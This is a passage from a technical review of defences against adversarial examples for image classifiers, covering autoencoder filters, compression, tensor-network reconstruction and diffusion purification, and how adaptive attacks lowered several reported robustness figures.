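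### Removing part of the perturbation alone

Niu and colleagues separated these two requirements by assuming the defender has the perturbation and can remove parts of it without changing the underlying image. As described earlier, removing a random 80% of an FGSM perturbation with ε = 8/255 hardly helped. By the formula above, the margin on most of those images was probably more than four times the correct label's original lead.

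Niu and colleagues repeated the test inside an autoencoder. They encoded the clean and adversarial images, then set random entries of the difference between the two codes to zero. For PGD, removing a quarter of the difference barely improved accuracy, while removing three quarters raised it to about 48%, compared with 79% on clean images. For FGSM with ε = 2/255, removing 80% raised accuracy by only 25.9 percentage points.

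These tests could overestimate how well a real filter would work, because they leave the clean image intact, which a real filter cannot do. They could also underestimate it, because they remove entries of the perturbation at random, while a trained filter might learn which ones do the most damage. The results therefore show that removing a large share of the perturbation is not enough by itself, but they do not set an upper limit on what a filter can achieve.

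### Filters trained on adversarial images

The most direct way to build a filter is to train an autoencoder on pairs of adversarial and clean images. In *Combatting Adversarial Attacks through Denoising and Dimensionality Reduction*, Sahay, Mahfuz and El Gamal (2018) trained one on 60,000 clean MNIST digits and 60,000 FGSM versions with ε = 0.25, with the clean digit as the target output in both cases. On test digits attacked with the same ε, the filter raised the classifier's accuracy from 2.55% to 95.96%.

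Two further results suggest that the autoencoder mainly learned what FGSM perturbations against this type of classifier look like. With the filter, accuracy averaged 95.55% under FGSM with ε up to 0.5, but only 85.3% under the fast gradient value method with L2 sizes up to 3.5. Accuracy was lower under the fast gradient value method even though its perturbations were much smaller, since an FGSM perturbation with ε = 0.5 has an L2 size of 14 before clipping.

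The filter also did worse when the FGSM perturbations came from a network with a different architecture from the classifier's. Average accuracy was 78.37%, even though these perturbations did slightly less damage than the others without the filter. All the perturbations in the filter's training data came from the classifier's own architecture.

Sahay and colleagues also tried compression without training on attacks. They encoded each digit with an ordinary autoencoder and trained a classifier on the codes. With 40 numbers per code, accuracy at ε = 0.25 rose from 2.55% to 46.29%. Compression alone removed some of the perturbation's effect, but much less than training on FGSM examples did.

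APE-GAN, the filter of Shen and colleagues, uses a generator and a discriminator, like AdvGAN, but for the opposite purpose. The generator receives an FGSM image and outputs a repaired one. Its loss combines the squared pixel difference from the clean image with a term that falls when the discriminator classifies the output as clean. Shen and colleagues then tested the filter on seven attacks, all made against the classifier alone. The table gives accuracy before and after filtering:

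| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS | 6.6% → 97.8% | 7.3% → 80.1% | 6.7% → 57.1% |
| FGSM | 3.7% → 97.2% | 22.2% → 73.6% | 27.1% → 59.9% |
| DeepFool | 2.9% → 97.8% | 1.7% → 80.8% | 1.6% → 54.1% |
| JSMA | 2.2% → 61.4% | 5.9% → 61.7% | 1.3% → 55.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 0% → 73.0% | 0% → 53.1% | 0% → 70.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 0% → 98.5% | 0% → 69.5% | 0.3% → 73.9% |
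| Carlini-Wagner L∞ | 0% → 98.8% | 0% → 67.8% | 0% → 73.0% |

On MNIST, a filter trained only on FGSM images removed almost all of the effect of L-BFGS and the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack. JSMA and the L0 Carlini-Wagner attack, which change a few pixels by a lot, survived far more often, probably because nearly every pixel in the training images changes by the same limited amount. A few large changes to a digit may also look like ink.

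On ImageNet, by contrast, accuracy after the L0 attack was close to accuracy after the other two Carlini-Wagner attacks. The classifier also varied between attacks, which may explain some of the differences between rows.

Larger steps weakened the protection. On MNIST, accuracy after filtering fell from 97.2% at ε = 0.3 to 79.0% at ε = 0.4. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 73.6% at ε = 0.1 to 36.6% at ε = 0.4. Filtering reduced accuracy on clean images by only 0.4 percentage points on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 1.1 on ImageNet.

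An autoencoder can also train on clean images only. Song, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Autoencoder-Based Denoising Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection*, with a small autoencoder and 18,135 photographs containing vehicles. The attack added only the sign of Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern from computer graphics, so every pixel value rose or fell by the same amount.

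The noise reduced the detector's mean average precision, which measures how well it labels and locates objects, from 0.289 to 0.164. Filtering raised it to 0.170, recovering about 5% of the loss. When imprecise locations were accepted, filtering raised the score from 0.278 to 0.308, but when locations had to be precise, it lowered the score from 0.168 to 0.160. Song and colleagues attribute the decline to fine detail lost in the reconstruction.

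The four-pixel example suggests that so much of the noise survived because the autoencoder compresses the image by combining blocks of 2 × 2 pixels, while the sign of a smooth pattern probably stays the same over wider patches. The results do not include filtered clean images, so they don't show how much of the remaining loss came from the filter.

### Matching the classifier's features

A denoiser trained on pixel differences can leave an error that hardly affects its loss but still changes the classifier's label. Suppose two denoisers each leave an error of magnitude 0.01 on every pixel of an MNIST image, so their squared pixel errors are equal. A unit in the classifier adds up the pixels with weights of +0.1 or −0.1. Errors with random signs typically shift this sum by about 0.03, while errors whose signs all match the weights shift it by 0.78.

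The residue can then grow as it passes through the network. If each layer enlarged it by 30%, it would be almost 14 times as large after ten layers. Sivamani (2019), in *Feature Losses for Adversarial Robustness*, calls this the error amplification effect and cites earlier work in which perturbations invisible in the image produced obvious noise in the classifier's internal features.

Liao and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2018, the high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD). It compares the classifier's internal features for the denoised image with those for the clean one. If D is the denoiser and f gives the features, training minimises a loss of the form

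‖f(D(x')) − f(x)‖².

Errors that the classifier amplifies now increase the loss more than errors that don't affect its output. According to Song and colleagues, HGD won the adversarial defence competition at the NIPS machine-learning conference.

HGD's denoiser is a U-Net, an autoencoder with extra connections that carry fine detail from the encoder to the decoder. Li, Tian and colleagues use the same design in *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders* (2019), because an ordinary bottleneck blurs more complex images and reduces accuracy even without an attack. These connections can also carry the perturbation, a disadvantage that Souri and colleagues avoided in their reconstruction network.

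Sivamani's own filter takes its features from VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet, instead of from the classifier it protects. The loss adds up squared differences at three layers and in the pixels. These are the accuracies under attacks with ε = 0.2 that ignored the filter:

| Filter | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, PGD | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGD | 95.9% | 83.3% | 48.9% | 42.2% |
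| Sivamani's autoencoder | 92.1% | 83.0% | 43.6% | 38.5% |

Features from an unrelated network were nearly as useful as those from the classifier. Sivamani reports identical undefended accuracies for both datasets, 22.1% under FGSM and 16.1% under PGD. At least one of these pairs is probably a mistake, so how much either filter helped is uncertain.

Folz, Palacio and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Defense based on Structure-to-Signal Autoencoders*, trained a filter to keep only the information the classifier uses. They first trained a large autoencoder to reproduce about 100 million photographs. They then adjusted only its decoder, using gradients from the classifier, so that the classifier kept its original accuracy on the reconstructed images. Because the encoder had never been trained with labels, they expected gradients through the filter to reveal edges and other structure instead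 of evidence for a class.

The researchers tested the filter on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with ResNet-50 and Inception v3. Attacks that used gradients calculated through the filter lowered accuracy much less than attacks on the unprotected classifiers. But when they made FGSM and basic iterative perturbations for the classifier alone and then applied the filter, accuracy fell about as much as it did without the filter. In one setting of the basic iterative method, ResNet-50's accuracy dropped from 75% to 0% with or without the filter.

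Folz and colleagues present this as a hypothetical worst case in which an attacker has bypassed the filter, but an attacker who had never heard of the filter would produce exactly the same perturbations. They explain convincingly that the filter preserves whatever is useful to the classifier, and that perturbations made from the classifier's gradient consist of just that.

Carlini-Wagner perturbations made for the classifier alone survived the filter less well. Folz and colleagues suspect that the attack fitted them too closely to the original classifier. The attack also used κ = 0, so the margin may have been too small for the perturbations to survive even slight changes by the filter.

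### Compression and low-rank reconstruction

JPEG compression can serve as a filter without any training. It represents each small block of the image as a sum of waves and rounds their strengths, with the coarsest rounding usually at high frequencies. Niu and colleagues compared it with several other filters on 1,000 ImageNet images. The attacks included MI-FGSM, an iterative version of FGSM that accumulates gradients from earlier steps. The table gives accuracy for some of the filters, with ε on the 0 to 255 scale:

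| Filter | Clean | FGSM, ε = 2 | FGSM, ε = 8 | MI-FGSM, ε = 8 | PGD, ε = 2 | PGD, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9% | 11.0% | 10.9% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| JPEG | 75.1% | 46.4% | 22.3% | 6.3% | 56.0% | 27.1% |
| Pixel deflection | 74.9% | 31.5% | 12.9% | 2.1% | 35.3% | 7.1% |
| Wavelet denoising and super-resolution | 74.2% | 31.8% | 22.4% | 4.1% | 27.6% | 7.1% |
| ACM | 70.0% | 58.2% | 37.3% | 35.4% | 62.5% | 53.7% |

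Without a filter, PGD was more effective than FGSM, but it was less effective after JPEG compression. Niu and colleagues note that FGSM produces larger distortions, so more of the perturbation remains after a filter removes part of it. PGD's repeated corrections may also fit the perturbation so closely to the classifier that small changes to the perturbation make it less effective. MI-FGSM did the most damage at ε = 8 with every filter in the table, perhaps because accumulating gradients averages out some of this close fit.

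Niu and colleagues designed the ACM filter after finding that no single frequency band accounted for the damage. ACM extracts features from the image, splits them into frequency bands with a wavelet transform, and compresses each band before rebuilding the image. High-frequency features pass through a bottleneck with a sixth of the channels, while low-frequency features lose spatial resolution. They trained ACM on only 400 ImageNet images and needed no adversarial examples.

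Under PGD with ε = 8, accuracy fell by 23.0 percentage points without compression of the three high-frequency bands and by 15.7 points without compression of the low-frequency band. A filter designed only for high-frequency noise would therefore have missed a good part of the benefit.

*Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (Lin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses low-rank reconstruction, which describes an image with far fewer numbers than it has pixels. For example, a 256 × 256 greyscale image is a matrix of 65,536 values, but a sum of ten patterns, each the product of one column and one row, takes only 5,120 numbers to specify. Such a sum reproduces regular structure well and tends to lose irregular detail. A tensor network extends the idea to arrays with more dimensions.

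The method, called tensor network purification (TNP), works on one image at a time and needs no training data:

1. Enlarge the image to 256 × 256 pixels if it is smaller.
2. Average it down to half that resolution and fit a tensor network to the result.
3. Enlarge this reconstruction and use it as the starting point for a fit at full resolution.
4. Refine the fit, with one penalty for moving away from the input and another for moving away from the enlarged low-resolution version.

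An ordinary fit would gradually restore the perturbation in the last step. To discourage this, the first penalty compares the input with the reconstruction plus an extra change. TNP recalculates this change at each iteration to make the reconstruction less structurally similar to the input.

Lin and colleagues argue that averaging makes perturbations resemble Gaussian noise, which tensor methods remove well. This fits the four-pixel example only for changes that vary from pixel to pixel. It also explains little of the method's effect on CIFAR-10, where the method enlarges each original pixel to an 8 × 8 block before averaging pairs. At that scale, averaging hardly mixes the changes to neighbouring original pixels, so the low-rank fit and the extra penalty probably account for most of the effect.

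They compared TNP with other reconstruction methods on CIFAR-10, using a conventionally trained classifier and AutoAttack with an L∞ limit of 8/255:

| Reconstruction | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 0.0% |
| Tensor ring | 94.3% | 1.0% |
| Tensor train | 87.3% | 36.1% |
| Quantised tensor train | 84.6% | 51.6% |
| PuTT, the method TNP builds on | 80.9% | 44.1% |
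| TNP | 82.2% | 55.3% |
| Deep image prior | 90.4% | 38.3% |
| Masked autoencoder | 88.3% | 1.6% |

The tensor ring copied clean images almost perfectly, but it also copied the perturbations. The masked autoencoder, which fills in hidden parts of an image, had a reconstruction error about a third larger than TNP's on clean images but offered almost no protection. Protection therefore depends on which information a filter loses as well as how much.

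TNP also helped when placed in front of an adversarially trained classifier, raising robust accuracy from 67.7% to 72.9% with hardly any loss on clean images. The tests used 512 images, so each of these filtered results has a standard error of about two percentage points. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 and a perturbation limit of 4/255, robust accuracy was 42.8% and clean accuracy was 65.4%.

### Are smaller perturbations easier to filter?

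If a filter weakens all of a perturbation's changes equally, a pruned perturbation should be easier to defeat than the full one. In the earlier five-pixel example, a filter would have to halve the full perturbation's effect, from 1.1 to the threshold of 0.55. Pruning from the largest change down left an effect of 0.6, so removing just over 8% of that would be enough. The pruned perturbation is easier to defeat because pruning used up most of its margin above the threshold, whatever its size.

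Pruned perturbations could be harder to filter out, because pruning leaves a few isolated changes and APE-GAN was much worse at removing sparse perturbations than dense ones on MNIST. No study appears to have tested this.

The nearest evidence comes from attacks that produce small perturbations. *AdvAD* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) builds a perturbation from 1,000 tiny changes. The method uses the schedule of a diffusion model, a type of image generator, but not its denoising network. At each step it predicts the final image, computes the classifier's gradient at that prediction, and uses the gradient to adjust the noise that determines the result. The changes get smaller as the process continues.

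A variant, AdvAD-X, skips the adjustment whenever the predicted image already fools the classifier, and reduces changes outside the regions most important for the label. Its largest changes averaged about half an 8-bit step against ResNet-50, so rounding would erase many of them. Li, He and colleagues therefore tested it on unrounded images. The table compares both versions with three other attacks designed to be hard to see:

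| Attack on ResNet-50 | Average L2 size | Success without a filter | Success after NRP | Average success after three filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDrop | 3.17 | 96.8% | 50.2% | 39.1% |
| SSAH | 2.65 | 99.7% | 25.6% | 21.5% |
| PerC-AL | 2.05 | 98.8% | 30.3% | 28.2% |
| AdvAD | 1.06 | 99.7% | 51.5% | 37.4% |
| AdvAD-X | 0.34 | 100% | 13.4% | 17.1% |

NRP is a feature-guided filter, and one of the other two filters uses a diffusion model. None of the attacks took any filter into account. AdvAD's perturbations survived NRP about twice as often as SSAH's despite being less than half as large in L2 norm, so a small L2 norm does not make a perturbation easy to filter.

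Li, He and colleagues attribute AdvAD's survival partly to spreading its changes evenly over the image. An even spread cannot be necessary, because AdvDrop survived just as well despite producing a visible grid of blocks. Li, He and colleagues expected AdvAD-X to be fragile because its changes are so small.

Margin may also explain the difference between the two versions. AdvAD keeps adding changes after the label has flipped, while AdvAD-X stops as soon as its predicted image is misclassified, which leaves little margin for a filter to remove. But AdvAD-X also produces smaller perturbations with a different spatial pattern, and the paper reports no margins. A clearer test would vary only κ in the Carlini-Wagner attack and measure how many examples survive each filter.

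The success rates also include mistakes that the filters themselves cause. After one of the three filters, the rates for all five attacks lay between 27.6% and 30.1%, even though the attacks' perturbations differed almost tenfold in L2 size. This suggests that most of the wrong labels would have occurred without any attack. In a separate test, the classifier took a vote over 100 noisy copies of each image. At the lowest noise level, it mislabeled 17.3% of clean images and 28.2% of AdvAD images, so the attack added about 11 percentage points.

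### Attacks that take the filter into account

Most of the results so far are from attacks made without knowledge of the filter. In an adaptive test, the attacker treats the filter and the classifier as one network. In the four-pixel example, averaging the pixels has the same effect on the score as averaging the weights, so the combined system has a weight of 0.2 on every pixel. The alternating perturbation no longer works against it, but (+ε, +ε, +ε, +ε) raises the score by 0.8ε.

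If the label flips when the score rises by 0.32, the attacker needs ε = 0.4 with the filter, four times the 0.1 needed without it. The filter makes the system more robust, but testing only the alternating perturbation would have suggested that it was invulnerable.

Li, Tian and colleagues ran such tests on MNIST, with an L∞ limit of 0.3 for FGSM and PGD. They included HGD and Defense-GAN, a filter that replaces each input with the closest image a GAN can generate. The third filter, AdvAE, is their own. Each attack targeted the complete system:

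| Defence | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 41.1% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| HGD | 98.3% | 57.1% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Defense-GAN | 92.2% | 87.8% | 44.0% | 36.5% |
| AdvAE | 99.1% | 96.9% | 94.8% | 82.7% |
| Adversarially trained classifier | 99.5% | 98.0% | 97.2% | 93.0% |

HGD provided no protection against PGD when the attack took it into account. In Sivamani's experiments, where the attacker ignored the filter, accuracy under PGD was 83.3%. The smaller perturbation limit of 0.2 and the different classifier could explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it. Li, Tian and colleagues also cite earlier work that found that MagNet, an autoencoder-based defence, had no robustness to fully informed attackers.

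AdvAE is an autoencoder that trains against attacks on the whole system while the classifier F stays fixed. Its weights minimise the average of

max L(F(AE(x + δ)), y) + λ·D(AE(x), x),

where the maximum is over all allowed perturbations and D measures how much the autoencoder changes a clean image. When the attacker ignored the filter, accuracy under PGD was 97.1%, only slightly above the 94.8% in the adaptive test.

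On MNIST, Li, Tian and colleagues set λ to zero, so nothing in the loss required the output to resemble a clean digit. AdvAE's robustness therefore seems to come from adversarial training, applied to an added network instead of the classifier. Li, Tian and colleagues put the computation for adversarial training at 10 to 30 times that of ordinary training, and AdvAE shares this drawback, but one trained autoencoder can protect several classifiers.

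The Carlini-Wagner column is harder to interpret because the paper states no limit on the size of that attack's perturbations. An attack that can make large enough changes should eventually fool almost any classifier, so some of the 82.7% may reflect a search that stopped too early.

When Sivamani's filter is in use, an image passes through the autoencoder and the classifier, and an attacker can compute gradients through both. Sivamani argues that the extra VGG-16 network makes such an end-to-end attack very difficult, but that network is used only in the training loss. He tested only attackers who did not know about the filter, as did Shen and colleagues and Sahay and colleagues. Sahay and colleagues deliberately left out fully informed attackers because they considered such attackers unlikely.

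Niu and colleagues ran an adaptive test on ACM, using PGD with full access to the filter and a random target label. After 50 iterations, the attack produced the target label on 3.3% of images. With ε = 4/255, accuracy was 58.7%, almost the same as the 59.0% in their main comparison. The attacks in the main comparison were probably made for the unprotected classifier, since an adversarially trained network tested there lost less than one percentage point of accuracy to PGD at ε = 8/255.

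Such a small difference calls for caution. Making a model predict one random label out of 1,000 is much harder than causing any mistake, and ACM's design may weaken the gradient. Its high-frequency features pass through a tanh function, and noise added before it pushes most of the outputs close to −1 or 1. At an output of 0.99, the slope of tanh is only 0.02. Some of the apparent robustness could therefore be due to gradient masking. An untargeted attack that does not depend on these gradients would help reveal this.

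The structure-to-signal filter shows why an adaptive evaluation should also include simple attacks. Perturbations computed from gradients through the filter were weak, but those computed without it succeeded. Testing only the attack through the filter, which was supposedly stronger, would have overestimated the filter's robustness.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their autoencoder for object detection, one of the two filters from 2025, against adaptive attacks. They also did not test it against FGSM, PGD or the Carlini-Wagner attack.

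Lin and colleagues tested TNP with AutoAttack and a version of PGD that averages over random outcomes, but they do not state whether the attacks went through the reconstruction. They argue that TNP is harder to attack because it has no fixed parameters. However, an attacker can run the same procedure, so this mainly makes the attack slower.

The running times suggest that the attacks took a shortcut. TNP needs about 12 seconds for one CIFAR-10 image, and the PGD test used 200 iterations with 20 samples each. Running the full reconstruction every time would take nearly 14 hours per image unless many runs could be done in parallel. Until someone attacks the complete procedure, the robust accuracy of 55.3% is best read as an upper bound, and the true figure may be far lower.

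## Purification with diffusion models

Diffusion purification adds noise to an image, then uses a diffusion model to clean it. A diffusion model is an image generator that has learned to remove Gaussian noise (independent random changes to every pixel value) at many different strengths. It normally creates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing the noise in small steps. For purification, it starts partway through this process, from an image that is still visible through the noise.

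Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced this method under the name DiffPure. It needs no adversarial examples for training and works in front of an existing classifier:

1. Mix the input with Gaussian noise up to a chosen level.
2. Let the diffusion model remove the noise step by step.
3. Classify the result.

The first step computes

x(t*) = √α·x' + √(1 − α)·z,

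where x' is the attacked image and z is noise with a standard deviation of 1. The noise time t* runs from 0 to 1, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* rises. In the second step, the model repeatedly estimates the direction in which the noisy image would become more typical of its training images, and moves the image a little that way. Ideally, this leaves the same picture without the perturbation.

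### How much noise to add

At t* = 0.1, the setting for DiffPure's main CIFAR-10 results, α is about 0.90. Diffusion models usually rescale pixel values to run from −1 to 1, so a change of 8/255 becomes about 0.063. Mixing shrinks this to 0.059 and adds noise to each pixel with a standard deviation of 0.32, more than five times the size of the perturbation.

The noise hides the pattern as a whole much less well than it hides the change to any single value. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image change by 8/255, the perturbation has a length of about 3.3 after the image is mixed with noise. The noise has a standard deviation of only 0.32 in any one direction, including the direction of the perturbation. Anyone who knew the original image and the pattern could therefore still detect the perturbation easily. Purification works only if the denoiser doesn't reconstruct the pattern as part of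 the image.

Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and attacked images become more alike as noise increases, but not how alike they are at a given level. A second theorem limits the distance between the purified image x̂ and the clean image x. With high probability,

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1)·C₁ + γ·C₂,

where γ grows with t* and C₁ and C₂ are constants. Without noise, the bound equals the size of the perturbation, and it only rises from there. It therefore captures the damage that noise does to the picture but not the benefit.

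In experiments on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell steadily as t* increased, while robust accuracy rose and then fell. The best t* was 0.075 for L∞ attacks, 0.1 for L2 attacks and 0.15 for a spatial attack, which shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values directly.

### Why the exact pattern matters less

Gaussian noise has the same strength in every direction, so, unlike the earlier pair-averaging filter, it hides an alternating perturbation and a uniform one of the same L2 size equally well. The perturbation's pattern matters only during denoising, which relies on what the training images look like. A single-pass filter trained on FGSM examples, by contrast, also learns what FGSM perturbations look like.

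Smooth changes are harder to remove. Suppose an attack brightens a patch of 16 × 16 pixels by 8/255 in one colour channel. Averaged over the patch's 256 pixels, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, while the brightening is 0.059. A good denoiser will probably keep the brightening, because real pictures contain bright patches. A checkerboard of the same strength is much less typical of photographs, so the denoiser is more likely to remove it along with the noise. Changes that resemble real content, such as the faint soccer ball that one ATN put in the corner of every photograph, should also be more likely to survive.

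Nie and colleagues compared DiffPure with classifiers that had each trained against one kind of attack. These are the robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50:

| Defence | L∞ attack, 8/255 | L2 attack, size 1 | Spatial attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against L∞ attacks | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| Trained against L2 attacks | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% |
| Trained against spatial attacks | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |
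| DiffPure | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |

DiffPure's accuracy varied far less between attacks, although it was lowest on the spatial one. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot handle colour-related corruptions because diffusion models are sensitive to colour. This fits the patch example, since a colour shift across the whole image is a very smooth change. Later tests suggest that DiffPure's figures in this table are too high, at least for the L∞ attack.

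### Lower scores in later tests

An attacker who takes DiffPure into account needs gradients through many denoising steps. Ordinary backpropagation stores every step, which takes too much memory, so Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which computes the gradients by solving a second equation instead. The method is exact in theory, but errors in the numerical solver can make the gradients inaccurate.

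Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, approximated the purifier with one that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so that they could backpropagate through it. They ran PGD with gradients from the adjoint method and from this approximation, averaging over several random runs of the purifier. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 74.4% with the adjoint method and 46.8% with the approximation. Much of the apparent robustness came from an attack that failed to find adversarial examples, as with L-BFGS on distilled networks.

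*ADBM* (2024) reduced the estimate again with another adaptive attack. The table shows DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit of 8/255, for two sizes of WideResNet, a common classifier:

| Test of DiffPure | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, original test (2022) | 70.6% | 71.3% |
| AutoAttack, approximate purifier (2023) | 63.6% | 66.1% |
| PGD, approximate purifier (2023) | 46.8% | 51.1% |
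| Stronger adaptive attack (2024) | – | 45.8% |

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) also cites 45.8% alongside the original 70.6%, though the two figures appear to come from different classifiers. The drop on the larger classifier is about 25 percentage points.

DiffPure's score for small L2 perturbations held up much better. With an L2 limit of 0.5, the original test gave 78.6%, and Lee and Kim's PGD test gave 79.5%. This fits the noise calculation, in which such a perturbation at t* = 0.1 is only about three times as large as the noise in its own direction, compared with ten times for a full L∞ perturbation of 8/255.

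Randomness during denoising also helps less than the original experiments suggested. Nie and colleagues reported 70.6% robust accuracy with random denoising and 39.9% with a deterministic version. Lee and Kim compared a random sampler with DDIM, which is usually deterministic, and found a gap of less than eight percentage points at t* = 0.1 and almost none at 0.2. Much of the original gap may have arisen because random systems are harder to attack, rather than because randomness improved purification.

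Two changes that had looked promising also failed under the stronger attack. GDMP steers the denoising towards the input image to preserve its content. Against an attack that treated the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged, robust accuracy was about 75% with or without this guidance. Against Lee and Kim's attack, it was 38.4% without guidance and 24.1% with it. Guidance based on structural similarity raised clean accuracy from 87.7% to 93.8% but cut robust accuracy to 6.9%. Guidance probably restores the perturbation along with the content, because it pulls the image back towards the attacked input.

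The other idea was to put DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained classifier. Nie and colleagues found that this helped, but in Lee and Kim's tests, purification at t* = 0.1 reduced one such classifier's robust accuracy from 69.0% to 58.2%. The purifier may turn small changes in its input into larger ones that the classifier wasn't trained to resist.

Lee and Kim's own method purifies each image eight times, starting with light noise and ending with heavier noise, and combines ten such runs. On CIFAR-10 with the smaller WideResNet, its robust accuracy under PGD was 55.8%, compared with 46.8% for DiffPure.

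### More noise where the classifier looks

Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*, add strong noise to the parts of an image that most influence the classifier and weak noise to the rest. They find these parts from the strength of the classifier's internal activations. For each of several blocks of the network, the method combines the activations at every location, enlarges the resulting map to the size of the image and normalises it. The mask M is 1 wherever at least one map exceeds a threshold, and 0 elsewhere. The noisy image is

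x = M·x(t_l) + (1 − M)·x(t_s),

where t_l is the longer noise time and t_s the shorter one.

Because the two regions have different noise levels, denoising takes place in two stages. The model first works on the heavily noised regions as if filling in missing parts of a picture, using the surroundings as a guide. Once the whole image has the same noise level, ordinary denoising removes the rest. (One of the paper's formulas swaps the two regions, but the text describes them in this order.)

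Filling in regions this way can produce the right texture but the wrong content. An existing remedy adds and removes noise up to 20 times at every step. Pei and colleagues replace these repetitions with a single larger jump, which needs only one extra pass through the denoising network per step. They report that this cuts time and memory by 90%, making it feasible to compute full gradients for adaptive tests.

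The method assumes that the most damaging changes lie in the regions that most influence the classifier's output. Xu and colleagues' results only partly support this, because their unrestricted attack also relied on changes elsewhere. Because the mask is derived from the attacked image, an attacker can also influence which regions receive strong noise. Pei and colleagues report better results than most adversarial training and purification methods on three datasets, against both PGD and AutoAttack.

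### NADD and its claimed record

*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta et al., 2026) reports 44.23% robust accuracy and 76.2% clean accuracy on ImageNet, and calls the robust accuracy a record for both diffusion purification and adversarial training. The robustness test used AutoAttack with an L∞ limit of 4/255 on 512 images. The classifier was apparently a ResNet-50, since the paper's other two classifiers are the WideResNets from the CIFAR-10 tests.

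The record is doubtful even among published purification results. In 2022, Nie and colleagues reported 44.39% for DiffPure under AutoAttack with the same limit, using a larger classifier, WideResNet-50-2, and 40.9% using ResNet-50. The 44.39% figure may be too high, for the reasons above, but it had already been published.

NADD's lead over other methods also mixes two attacks. The caption of the ImageNet comparison describes all the results as AutoAttack scores, but most of the figures for competing methods match Lee and Kim's PGD results, including the previous best of 42.15%. The choice of attack matters a great deal for purifiers, as these CIFAR-10 results with WideResNet-28-10 and an L∞ limit of 8/255 show:

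| Defence | Clean accuracy | Under PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained classifier | 87.5% | 66.0% | 63.4% |
| DiffPure | 90.1% | 46.8% | 63.6% |
| Eight rounds of purification | 90.2% | 55.8% | 70.5% |
| NADD | 90.2% | 59.5% | 71.1% |

All three purifiers beat the adversarially trained classifier under AutoAttack but do worse under PGD. Judged by the stronger attack on each defence, the adversarially trained classifier does best. Lee and Kim recommend PGD with averaged gradients for testing diffusion purifiers because AutoAttack is less suited to random defences. If NADD's ImageNet score comes from AutoAttack, a PGD test could well lower it.

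The adversarially trained classifiers in NADD's ImageNet comparison date from 2019 to 2021, and newer ones can be much harder to fool. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the strongest classifier in that comparison, a ResNet-50, and a more recent ConvNeXt-B. On the same images, PGD with a limit of 4/255 fooled the ResNet-50 32.2% of the time and the ConvNeXt-B 14.2%. NADD's result is therefore best described as a high score for purification in front of a ResNet-50, not as a record for adversarial robustness on ImageNet.

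NADD's main idea is to add much more noise than DiffPure and then steer the image back towards the input. After an ordinary denoising step has produced an image d, the correction computes

(1 − w)·d + w·(x' + u),

where w is a weight between 0 and 1 and u is a small random shift. The shift keeps the target in a ring around the input, close enough to preserve the content but not identical to the attacked image.

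Judging by the formula, the extra noise may not contribute much. With the CIFAR-10 settings, w is above 0.85 at every correction, so each correction replaces most of the noisy image with the attacked input. The random shift is unlikely to cancel the perturbation, because a random direction in 3,072 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to it. Most of the purification probably happens after the corrections stop, when the noise level is fairly low. Nguyen and colleagues found that robust accuracy fell almost to zero if the corrections never stopped. But robustness also improved as they added more noise, up to a point, so the early noise seems to have some effect.

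NADD has a clearer advantage in speed. On an H100, a data-centre processor, it needed 1.08 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 4.13 for DiffPure and 46.98 for Lee and Kim's eight rounds. The paper reports that NADD is 47 times faster than Lee and Kim's method, but these figures give a ratio of about 43. Even at NADD's speed, purifying a million images on one H100 would take more than 12 days.

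### What purification does to a perturbation

Wang and colleagues also examined how purifiers respond to changes in their input. They purified an image, added random changes of ±16/255 to every value, and purified it again, with five different random patterns. For purifiers that involve randomness, they averaged ten runs each time. They then sorted the pixel values into three groups:

- *Purified* values hardly differed from the first purified image, whatever the added change.
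- *Smooth* values always moved in the same direction, whether the added change was positive or negative.
- *Sensitive* values still depended on the added change, or responded inconsistently.

Wang and colleagues conclude that purification rarely recovers the original pixels. More often, it smooths the perturbation or changes it so that it no longer follows the attacker's pattern.

The evidence is indirect because the changes were random, not adversarial. Some smooth values could also be due to chance. All five comparisons use the same first image, so an unusually high average for that image makes every later average look like a decrease. If the differences came only from random variation between runs, all five would have the same sign about a third of the time. Wang and colleagues count only differences above 2/255, but ten runs may not be enough to keep random variation below that level.

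The same study tested whether perturbations made for one purifier also defeat others. The attacker had full access to a simple diffusion purifier with three denoising steps, but not to the purifiers under test. The test used 500 ImageNet-style photographs, an L∞ limit of 4/255, and a normally trained ResNet-50 classifier. Clean accuracy is the share of correct labels that stay correct after purification when there is no attack. The last two columns show attack success rates.

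| Purifier | Clean accuracy | PGD on the classifier alone | PGD through the simple purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 87.0% | 31.4% | 94.2% |
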